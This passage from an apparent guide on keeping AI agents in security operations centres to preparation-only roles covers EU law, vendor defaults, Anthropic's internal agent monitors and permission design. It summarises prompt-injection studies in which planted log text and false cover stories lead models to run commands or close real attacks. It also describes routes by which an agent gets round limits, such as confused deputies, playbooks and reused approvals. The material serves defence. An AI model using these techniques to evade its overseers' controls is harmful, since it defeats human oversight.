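Annex III also covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. Most SOC tools examine employees' accounts to find outside intruders, but some score the employees themselves to find insiders who might steal data. Tools that score employees may well fall into the employment category.

Its provider might then rely on Article 6(3), which exempts AI that performs only a "preparatory task". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this exemption strictly. Indexing, searching and linking information can qualify. In the Commission's example, an AI gives an official deciding on public benefits the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but doesn't analyse the case. If the AI instead produces a specific recommendation or evaluation, the Commission regards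 it as playing a decisive role, and the exemption does not apply.

A preparation-only limit allows far more than the guidelines count as preparatory. In the sign-in case, finding and linking the log entries would probably qualify. A note that the account looks compromised and should be disabled would not, even if the analyst decides and disables the account herself. Limiting an AI to preparation therefore doesn't take it out of the high-risk category if its use is on the list. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* makes the same point about employment, where an AI may be high-risk if it heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even if a manager remains formally responsible for the decision.

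A listed system also cannot use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability, behaviour or location. The law firm Faegre Drinker thinks this is particularly relevant to monitoring tools that score behaviour. Under the guidelines, a customs system that uses data about companies to assess the risk of their goods is not profiling, because it evaluates the goods and not a person.

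By analogy, an AI that assesses whether a foreign sign-in was genuine is evaluating the sign-in, while an AI that ranks employees by how likely they are to leak files is evaluating the employees. The analogy isn't perfect, since many tools check a sign-in against the employee's usual location and behaviour. But it gives an organisation a practical reason to keep tools that look for intruders separate from tools that score staff.

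Providers classify their own systems. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database before buying. Its guidelines are a non-binding draft, but Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation anyway. Secure Privacy also says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

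### Automated decisions about accounts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more likely to affect containment. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention.

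Whether this covers an account suspension depends on whose account it is and how long the suspension lasts. Locking the finance employee out of her email for half an hour is unlikely to affect her significantly enough to be covered. Suspending a customer's bank account for a week, or the account a driver uses to get work, may well be covered. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud.

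A person's approval helps legally only if she really considers the case. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was making automated decisions when it calculated credit scores that lenders relied on heavily. An AI's proposed verdict could raise the question of whether it is also an automated decision if analysts always accept it and the consequences for the person it concerns are serious.

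An accountable owner who pre-authorises an AI to disable employees' accounts within set limits shouldn't assume that the same authorisation can cover customers' accounts. The action is technically identical, but the legal risk is much greater.

### Dispositions and reporting deadlines

Dispositions have legal consequences because several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. These include NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, and DORA, its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents.

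| Rule | What starts the deadline | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours |
| DORA | The firm classifies an incident as major | Within 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after it became aware of the incident |
| SEC rules | The company determines that an incident is material to investors | Within four business days |

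These deadlines depend on what an organisation knows or has decided, and an AI can make both unclear. Suppose an AI labels the finance employee's alert an attack at 9:45 on Friday evening, and no analyst opens the case until Monday. The company would say it became aware on Monday. A regulator could reply that the company's own system had identified the attack on Friday. A preparation-only ceiling strengthens the company's argument because it makes the AI's label only a proposal, but it doesn't excuse leaving that proposal unread all weekend.

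If an AI can escalate a case to "major incident" by itself, a false alarm may start a four-hour deadline for notifying a financial regulator. Whether an incident is major or material also depends on lost revenue, affected customers and investors' likely reaction, and little of that appears in security logs. The AI can gather the facts and calculate the deadline, but a person should classify the incident.

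### Official guidance

Government guidance addresses human oversight more directly than these laws do, but it is only advice. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems, but it lets each organisation choose which decisions people must make. A SOC could follow the framework either by strictly limiting AI to preparation or by letting it act within carefully documented limits.

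In December 2025 the US cyber agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight of the AI and a plan for its failure. This is consistent with Ghanem, who treats systems with physical effects separately and more strictly. A company that runs pumps or turbines has good reason to follow the advice even where no law requires it, and a customer or insurer may make it binding by contract.

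### What products allow by default

Because the law leaves much open, a product's default settings often determine what an AI may do in practice. Microsoft Perception, a system of security agents, became generally available in November 2026. Its red agents simulate attacks, its blue agents detect and investigate them, and its green agents fix weaknesses. Microsoft says that Perception asks for approval before "critical actions", gives agents only the access they need, and logs everything they do. Customers set the guardrails and role-based permissions.

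This is approve-to-execute for some actions and independence for the rest. The boundary depends on the meaning of "critical", which Microsoft's product page doesn't define, so a buyer who wants people to make every disposition has to ask whether closing an alert counts as critical. The page also describes the green agents inconsistently. In one passage they "remediate and harden", which means they change the organisation's defences, and in another they only recommend actions. Changes to security controls are among the decisions reserved for people, so a buyer needs to know which description is right.

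Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, argues that the product's value lies in autonomous action, where Microsoft "for now" keeps a human in the loop. Microsoft advises customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation as their confidence grows. This is reasonable advice for choosing an agent's current level of automation, but it includes no upper limit. Because Microsoft also charges for Perception by consumption, customers have to set that limit themselves.

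When Perception was still in public preview, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* suggested measuring investigation accuracy, the false alarm rate, the time analysts spend on review, and the share of recommendations they have to correct. It also advised checking that the agents' inputs, decisions, approvals and outcomes form a complete audit record. These measures would work well for a preparation-only trial, but none of them directly counts missed attacks.

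Other products act without human approval. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves some alerts itself, so it makes dispositions. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender XDR, can disable an account or cut off a compromised computer during an attack. Customers can exclude particular accounts from it and reverse its actions afterwards. Like an existing playbook, this feature can run alongside an AI agent confined to preparation, provided the owner knows about it and has decided that it falls outside the ceiling. If nobody has checked, the policy is wrong about who makes containment decisions.

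The security company Darktrace sells products that learn an organisation's normal behaviour and respond to deviations from it. Darktrace says its email product can act on malicious messages by itself if the customer has enabled autonomous response, so the customer's main choice is whether to enable it. Holding a suspicious email usually does little damage and is easy to reverse, so many organisations that would never let an AI isolate a server may be comfortable letting one hold email.

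The same vendor can offer an assistant that only advises, an agent that waits for approval and a feature that acts immediately. Before setting a limit on AI, an owner should list every product that can already close an alert, disable an account or isolate a machine, including features that came with an older licence.

### What surveys report

The most detailed figures on how much autonomy SOCs allow AI come from a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, which benefits when customers trust autonomous response.

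| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% |

Approve-to-execute is by far the most common arrangement in this survey. The 13% of respondents whose AI only recommends come closest to a strict preparation-only limit. Both groups, which together make up 83% of respondents, reported keeping a person in control of remediation.

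But the question covers remediation, not dispositions. A SOC could belong to the 13% and still let its AI close thousands of alerts a day. Respondents may also have understood "AI" differently. Bali (2026), in *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* on Darktrace's blog, notes that email filters and firewalls often need to block threats autonomously. Many organisations have such filters, some of which use machine learning. If everyone had counted them, the share reporting independent action would probably have been well above 14%. The figure is better evidence of how people describe their newer AI tools than of how often software acts alone.

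Executives were more likely than other respondents to say their AI had high autonomy (18%). Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their organisations are. That may be right, but a gap of a few percentage points could also arise by chance, and the breakdown doesn't give the number of executives who answered. Equally, some practitioners may not know about every automatic feature their company has switched on. An owner can settle the question for one organisation by comparing what managers believe with the product settings.

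Bali also reports that 74% of respondents are limiting AI's autonomy until its explainability improves, while 89% say they already have good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% gave both answers, so a lack of visible reasoning can't fully explain their caution. They may doubt that the explanations reflect what the system did, or they may worry about the consequences of a wrong action, which no explanation removes. Darktrace interprets the results to mean that better explanations will lead to trust, a view that favors the explainable autonomous products it sells.

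Independent figures on SOCs are scarce. The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* seemed more reluctant than Darktrace's respondents, but 25 interviews can't establish how common an arrangement is. Anthropic measured what agents do, rather than what people say about them, in a broader analysis of millions of interactions in which its Claude models used tools. According to a summary in the AI newsletter Latent Space, about 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

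About half of those calls were for software engineering, so they are limited evidence about security teams. Agents also make so many calls that even a 0.8% rate can produce many irreversible actions. An agent that made 10,000 calls a day would take 80 of them daily. A SOC should find out which actions those are and whether a person approved them, because a low average doesn't show either.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

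Anthropic has published unusually specific figures about its oversight of agents inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to show the public how AI companies use AI to build AI. One of the measurements concerns how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists its three parts as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that these are how much of the agents' activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often it flags an agent's behaviour.

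Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The oversight works in three stages:

1. An automatic "online" monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.
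2. An "offline" monitor examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review.
3. That review passes about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people.

People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. This implies that the agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people review about one in every 1 to 2 million of them through this process.

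Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse of a preparation-only ceiling. The clearest difference is what happens when no person responds:

| | Anthropic's agents | SOC with a preparation-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| What the process examines | Everything the company's own agents do | Alerts about possible attacks |
| If no person responds | The action goes ahead unless the monitor blocks it | The alert stays open and the AI contains nothing |
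| What people see | About 50 cases a week | Every alert, if the team can keep up |

At Anthropic, software both takes the actions and decides which of them to stop. In Ghanem's terms, people act as supervisors rather than operators. The online monitor is still a control, because it can stop an action before it takes effect, which a weekly human review can't do. But it isn't human approval, and a SOC that copied it would be letting software act within pre-authorised limits, with an automatic check.

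The figures also can't serve as a benchmark for an alert queue. A billion agent decisions include a vast number of ordinary steps, such as opening a file or running a test, most of which nobody had reason to suspect. An alert exists because a detection rule has already flagged something as suspicious. If a SOC with 4,484 alerts a day passed only one in 2,000 to its analysts, they would see about two a day. That would be safe only if the software almost never left a real attack among the rest.

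A low block rate can also mean either that individual agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic concludes from its monitoring, or that the monitor fails to recognise misbehaviour. Vendors' agreement figures have the same weakness. To distinguish a well-behaved agent from a weak monitor, someone has to plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor stops. If the monitor is a Claude model, it may share the agents' blind spots, so the planted cases should include mistakes the agents have made.

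Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices and track such measurements. Until the evaluators report, the figures come only from Anthropic.

A SOC that lets AI act within set limits could still find it useful to track coverage (the share of the AI's actions that are independently checked), latency (how long each check takes) and escalation rate (how many cases reach a person). For a SOC that limits AI to preparation, latency is the most useful of the three, measured as the time between the AI's proposal and the analyst's decision.

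Anthropic's 30,000 agents do research and engineering. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that for this share of the work, the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of this describes how Anthropic's security team handles attacks on the company, including who closes a security alert or disables an employee's account.

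Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have stated publicly whether or where they limit AI in their own SOCs. Microsoft's description of Perception covers what customers can do with the product, not how Microsoft's own analysts divide work with AI. A buyer who hears that a leading AI company "runs its security on agents" should ask for the same details as from any other vendor, starting with whether a person decides dispositions and who can disable an account.

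## Writing the limit down and enforcing it in permissions

The accountable owner has to write down a limit that keeps AI to preparation, and engineers have to configure the tools to match, because neither the law nor a product's default settings will impose one. A sentence such as "AI assists and people decide" is too vague for an engineer to tell whether the agent may mark a ticket as a confirmed attack or whose mailbox it may search.

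The limit is best recorded in a table with one row for each workflow. Each row lists the workflow, the highest level of autonomy for each class of action, the accountable owner, the point at which a person approves, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. It's better to fill in the first version from the current tool settings than from the policy, because the settings may include permissions that nobody remembers granting.

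### A row for the sign-in alert

The table below shows the row for the finance employee's alert under the strict reading of the ceiling, with each part of the row on its own line. In Ghanem's levels, the AI plays no part at L0; at L1 it proposes and a person acts; at L2 it acts after a person approves; and at L4 it works alone.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Foreign sign-in to an employee's account, starting when the travel-speed rule raises an alert |
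| Read | L4: sign-in logs, device records, mailbox rules and session activity for the account in the alert, but no message contents |
| Write (case record) | L4: adds notes, evidence and a proposed verdict |
| Write (disposition) | L1: recommends closing or escalating the alert |
| Write (containment) | L1: recommends disabling the account, ending its sessions, isolating the laptop or turning off a forwarding rule |
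| Send | L1: drafts questions for the phone call to the employee |
| Spend | L0 |
| Delete | L1: recommends quarantining a file |
| Accountable owner | Chief information security officer, by name |
| Approval point | The analyst on duty records the disposition and performs containment under her own login. For executives and administrators, the incident lead decides |
| Remaining risk | A misleading summary could persuade the analyst to close a real attack. Each factual statement links to a log entry, and she can search the logs herself |
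| Reopened by | Any change the agent makes outside the case record, a missed attack that someone traces to its summary, a new model or tool, or the row's expiry date |

Writes need three lines because the class covers both adding a note and closing the alert. A single line reading "Write: L4" would let the agent close the alert, while "Write: L1" would stop it from adding a note.

The owner's entry should include a role as well as a name, so that the duty passes to a successor. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving the owner authority to suspend the agent.

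Under approve-to-execute, these parts of the row change:

| Part of the row | New entry |
|---|---|
| Write (disposition) | L2: closes or escalates the alert after the analyst approves |
| Write (containment) | L2: performs one action on one account or machine after the analyst approves it |
| Approval point | The analyst approves each action in a queue, and requests that nobody answers expire |
| Remaining risk | Also: a fault in the approval step could let the AI act without approval or on the wrong account |
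| Reopened by | Also: any action without a matching approval |

An owner can mix the two, for example by letting the AI disable accounts after approval while analysts still close every alert themselves.

Sometimes the tools can't enforce an entry. For example, if a ticketing system grants editing and closing as a single permission, an agent that can edit tickets can also close them. The agent could write its notes to a separate system instead. Otherwise, the owner has to either record the gap and a manual check that covers it, or lower the level to one the tools can enforce.

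### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

Adding the row to the agent's prompt, for example by telling the agent never to disable an account, would be the quickest way to apply it but wouldn't enforce it. The identity system doesn't check the prompt, so if the agent's account has permission to disable other accounts, its request will succeed whatever the prompt said.

Instructions that limit a model to investigating do help. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for reading cloud logs and running commands, then planted 32 malicious entries in the logs, many of them disguised as routine repair steps. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so they did no damage. When the prompt allowed the models to fix problems, they ran the planted command word for word in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompt told them to only investigate and report, the rate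 fell to zero for four models and below 2% for three more, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran the command in 30% of trials.

Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better, but even Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 0.6% is too high for a security boundary when attackers can write to the logs as often as they like.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with an instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, and they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request. In a SOC with a working approval step, a model that requests approval has followed the instruction, so this figure overstates how often the models ignored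 it.

The inconsistent answers are better evidence. Jing set the models to minimise randomness, yet the five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jing concludes that a prompt can ask a model to follow a rule but can't enforce it.

### Text from attackers in ordinary evidence

Prompt injection makes the problem worse because an attacker needs no access to the SOC to put text in the logs its agent reads. The attacker chooses the username that the log records when a sign-in fails and the URL that the server logs when they probe a website.

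*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), CISA (2026) and four other agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. It gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Filters that look for injected instructions are not reliable enough to replace permissions. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted entries and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and service names apparently made the text look routine.

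Injected text can also distort the agent's preparation without making it take any action. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in synthetic logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to label and summarise them. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority made the model label 68% of the malicious entries harmless, but this fell to 15% when the prompt explained that log fields were untrusted data.

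The summaries were more vulnerable. Without defences, text that imitated the structure of a log and a finished verdict distorted 96% of them. It still distorted 38% when the model had to use a fixed template. The distorted summaries produced without defences left the attack out or played it down, but almost never described it as harmless, so a check that looks only for a wrong verdict would miss the problem.

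Newer models resist crude injection, but false information can still mislead them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, in a simulated company based on Google's published infrastructure. Fixed instructions in the logs caused flash-lite to close one attack, but Gemini 4 closed none because of them. Canale then had another model play an attacker who writes a text, learns the verdict and tries again.

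| | Gemini 4 | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it closed with no planted text | 4 of 28 | 19 of 46 |
| Share of the rest it closed after one attempt | 17% | 22% |
| Share of the rest it closed after all attempts | 17% (up to four) | 56% (up to eight) |

The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised the activity for urgent maintenance. An instruction to treat log text as data doesn't help much, because a cover story is data, though false. Real attackers can seldom see a SOC's verdicts, but hiding them would not have protected Gemini 4, because every successful attack on it worked on the first attempt.

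Permissions can't keep a cover story out of the summary, which is why the row lists a misleading summary as a remaining risk.

If an owner decides to let the model close alerts, a fixed rule outside the model can also limit which ones. In Canale's complete system, other software scores each alert's risk. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it reports confidence of at least 0.9. In the first three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three new simulations.

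The risk rule was more dependable than the confidence rule. Canale also trained a small model that reported 0.9 confidence for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it. One version lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A limit should therefore use values that the model doesn't produce.

### Turning the row into controls

Five controls enforce the row. The agent's identity comes first because the other permissions depend on it.

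The agent needs its own account in every system it uses. If it works under an analyst's login, it inherits her right to disable accounts, and the logs record its actions as hers. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against sharing secret keys between agents or keeping the same keys indefinitely. An attacker who steals such a key can act as a trusted agent, and the logs look legitimate.

Next, engineers limit what that account can read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to set the narrowest workable access. For the sign-in alert, they could look like this:

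- Tool list: the agent has tools for searching logs and looking up mailbox rules, but none for managing accounts.
- Use: it may look up mailbox rules only while a sign-in alert is open.
- Arguments: it may look up only the account in the alert.
- Data: the tool returns forwarding addresses but no message contents.
- Delegation: if the agent starts a helper agent, the helper gets only the access that its own task needs.

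When an agent finds a suspicious forwarding rule, a natural next step is to check whether other mailboxes forward to the same outside address. An agent that can look up only one account can't do this. An owner might therefore allow that one search across the whole company, since it reveals forwarding rules but not messages.

A person should draw up these permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, when asked to work out the permissions for a task, left out necessary ones and included sensitive ones that the task didn't need.

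The third control is to give the agent no credentials for containment. Under the strict reading, its account has no permission to disable accounts or isolate machines, and it can't reach any password, key or open session that would let it do so. Shah makes the same point about agents that investigate faults, arguing that an injected instruction can't make a read-only agent run an attacker's code or give itself more rights.

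Some products keep the credentials in a vault, which makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault, in 2026. The agent completed its requests without holding a reusable credential, and the vault sent none to unrelated services. A vault like this makes credentials harder to steal, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with them. If the vault will disable an account whenever the agent asks, the agent can perform containment. A strict ceiling requires a vault that offers this agent no containment connection.

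It also matters which software refuses a forbidden action. Jing tried 117 ways of disguising a dangerous command, again counting requests for approval as permission:

| Protection | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Jing's full set of policy checks | 30.8% |
| The same checks plus an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where programs can write | 7.7% |

The policy checks examined what the agent asked for, so a differently worded command could sometimes pass, while the sandbox restricted what the command could do once it ran. A SOC should therefore deny the agent the right to disable accounts in the identity system's own permissions, and treat any filter on the agent's requests as an extra precaution. Jing is an independent researcher who tested his own design on one Windows computer, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The final version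 also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks.

The fourth control is a queue for proposed actions. Each entry should contain one action from a short list, one target, the evidence and an expiry time. Jing's design accepts requests in a similar fixed format, which is easier to check than a free-form command. Under the strict reading, no software acts on the queue, and the analyst performs each action in the usual console. Under approve-to-execute, a separate program with its own credentials carries out approved entries.

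That program should do nothing when it receives no answer or when something breaks. In Jing's system, a request that nobody answers expires as a refusal. But when Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, such as by removing the policy file, it failed safely in only 87.5% of the tests. An owner should run such tests before relying on the queue.

Finally, approve-to-execute needs an approval that covers only the exact action and target the analyst saw. Suppose she approves disabling the finance employee's account, and the stored request then changes to cover the whole finance department. If the approval is tied only to a request number, the program will lock out the whole department. Before acting, it has to compare the current request with the one she approved and reject it if they differ.

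Jing's first version lacked this comparison. In two of seven tests, a file that had been changed after approval still ran and deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven changed files ran. An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Without that rule, an agent could use Monday's approval to disable the finance employee's account again on Thursday.

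The program should also check at the moment of acting that the agent still has permission, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision. Product makers are moving in this direction. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a design decision that Microsoft accepted in September 2026 for its agent governance toolkit. The decision calls for each approval to apply to a specific action, and for the action to be refused if the approval process fails.

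### Routes around the limit

An agent without permission to disable accounts may still be able to get them disabled indirectly, usually through playbooks, tickets, other agents or shared identities.

A playbook normally runs with the SOAR platform's permissions, so the limits on the agent's account don't apply to it. The remedy is to let the agent start only a few playbooks that gather evidence, and to run those under the agent's own account. If someone later adds a containment step to one of them, the step will fail because the agent's account lacks permission for it. Under the platform's account, the step would work, and the agent would gain a containment power without anyone changing the agent's row.

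Tickets are easier to overlook, because editing one can trigger an automatic action. The agent might set a ticket's severity to "critical", and an old rule might then isolate the computer listed in it. Engineers should list the automatic rules that respond to ticket changes and check which fields trigger them. The agent can then write its proposed verdict in a field that triggers nothing. Rules that close cases or contain attacks should run only when the change comes from a person's account.

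If the triage agent can't disable an account but can ask an IT support agent with wider rights to do it, the limit has failed, even though each agent stayed within its own permissions. Security specialists call the second agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues for checking at the design stage how permissions across several agents might combine. The remedy is for the second agent to carry out only what the first agent could do itself. Each request must therefore carry the identity of the agent that started it, and the software that performs the action must check that identity.

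Agents must not be able to approve each other's requests. Having two agents check each other does not reliably separate duties, because an attacker who can deceive both can obtain both the request and the approval. Only a person's account should be able to approve an action, and no agent should have access to that account.

Many SOCs use the same agent for several workflows. Suppose the agent that investigates sign-ins also removes phishing emails, so it has permission to delete messages. If it uses one identity for both jobs, an instruction planted in a sign-in log could lead it to delete mail. Each workflow should have its own identity, and the software that starts the workflow, not the agent, should choose it. If the tools don't support this, then for each class of action, the owner should limit the shared identity to the lowest level allowed in any of its workflows' rows, and change the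 other rows to match.

Before switching the agent on, engineers should use its account to try all these routes: disabling a test user, starting a containment playbook, marking a test ticket as critical and asking a more powerful agent for help. Every attempt at containment should fail. Reading the configuration isn't enough. Jing found four faults in his own system, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design.

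### Sentinel-RL's permission tiers

Sentinel-RL, in which a trained program chooses each investigative step and a language model explains the result, shows how these controls can fit together. Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort the system's actions into three tiers. The table compares these tiers, and the system's treatment of low-confidence alerts, with a preparation-only limit.

| Part of the design | What happens | Under a preparation-only ceiling |
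|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: queries and log searches | The system runs them automatically and logs them | Allowed |
| Tier 2: reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox | The system acts automatically after a second AI agent, the critic, approves the reasoning | Not allowed, because no person decides |
| Tier 3: disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network | The system acts after an analyst clicks to approve | Allowed under approve-to-execute, but not under the strict reading |
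| Alerts below a confidence threshold | The system archives them, and people may review them if they choose | Not allowed, because archiving is a disposition |

Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe Tier 2 inconsistently. In their architecture description, the system can't change any infrastructure until a person approves, and a later table requires the same approval for any configuration change. Yet Tier 2 performs containment with no person involved. A buyer who read only the architecture description would believe the system stayed within the limit.

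The critic doesn't replace a person. It checks whether the system has cited enough evidence for its proposal, so it might miss that the inbox belongs to someone running payroll that day. It is also a language model, so the same cover story might deceive both it and the agent it checks.

The archive may violate the limit more seriously than containment does, because it affects far more cases. The design also has a rule that sends highly uncertain decisions to a person. Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't explain which rule applies when an alert has both low confidence and high uncertainty, which will often happen.

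Several of the other safeguards would be useful at any level of autonomy. The system must write a script for undoing each action it proposes and attach it to the ticket. It first tests containment on a simulated copy of the network to see whether isolating a machine would cut off something essential. An administrator can switch the whole system back to rule-based monitoring in under a minute.

Neither these safeguards nor the tiers have published test results. Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured how fast the system loaded data and raised alerts, how accurately it identified attacks, and how long it took to produce a recommendation. They give a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but the stages they timed end when the explanation is ready for the analyst, so the figure excludes the time she takes to read it and decide.

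To bring the design within a strict ceiling, a SOC could leave Tier 1 as it is, remove the system's credentials for Tiers 2 and 3, and send proposals for those tiers to a queue for analysts to carry out. Low-confidence alerts would stay open at the bottom of the analysts' queue instead of going to the archive. For approve-to-execute, the SOC could keep the approval button and extend it to Tier 2, provided the tools that isolate machines and quarantine inboxes reject any request without a matching approval.

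## Keeping the human decision real

Permissions can stop an AI from closing an alert, but they can't make the analyst who closes it think about the case. If she accepts every proposal, the AI is making the decisions and she is only entering them. The record shows her name, login and a time whether or not she thought about the case.

The AI can influence her before it proposes anything. Suppose that in the finance employee's case it searches the sign-in logs but never looks for mail-forwarding rules. Its summary first suggests that the foreign address probably belongs to the company's remote-access service, then adds that the device passed the second authentication factor and recommends closing the alert. Even if everything it reports from the logs is true, the AI has chosen which evidence she sees, supplied an innocent explanation for it, and given her an answer before she has considered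 the question. To disagree, she would have to think of the forwarding rules herself and find time to search for them.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that researchers distinguish. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. If the analyst closes the alert because the AI wrongly recommended it, she makes an error of commission. If she never learns of the forwarding rule because the AI didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission, which hiding the recommendation from her wouldn't have prevented.

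### Experiments on automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems or take advice from them. Experts and novices both over-relied on the machine, as did teams and individuals. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, as they do on most SOC shifts.

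Ghanem also notes from the same review that experts lost vigilance when the automation was consistently right and regained it when reliability varied. If a SOC installs a more accurate AI, its analysts may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. They showed photographs of meals to 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In some conditions, participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. In others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The table gives the results for finding the ingredient.

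| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI helped overall, but on the meals it got wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people with no AI. Cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for interrupting quick acceptance than for having people make their own judgement first.

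The participants were laypeople who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. An analyst knows more about her task and has more at stake, but she probably sees a wrong proposal less often than one time in four, which makes it harder to stay alert. The effect may well go in the same direction in a SOC, but the percentages will probably differ.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A SOC that lets its analysts vote on which review screen to use could easily end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest AI errors.

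People often abandon their own judgement even when they form it first. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions and then decided whether to switch to one of two AI answers. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, and highly confident people kept their own answer just 38.1% of the time. Most of this switching was sensible, since people working alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, while human-AI teams got 81.7%. So a low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In a SOC, though, the analyst may be the better judge when the AI lacks local knowledge.

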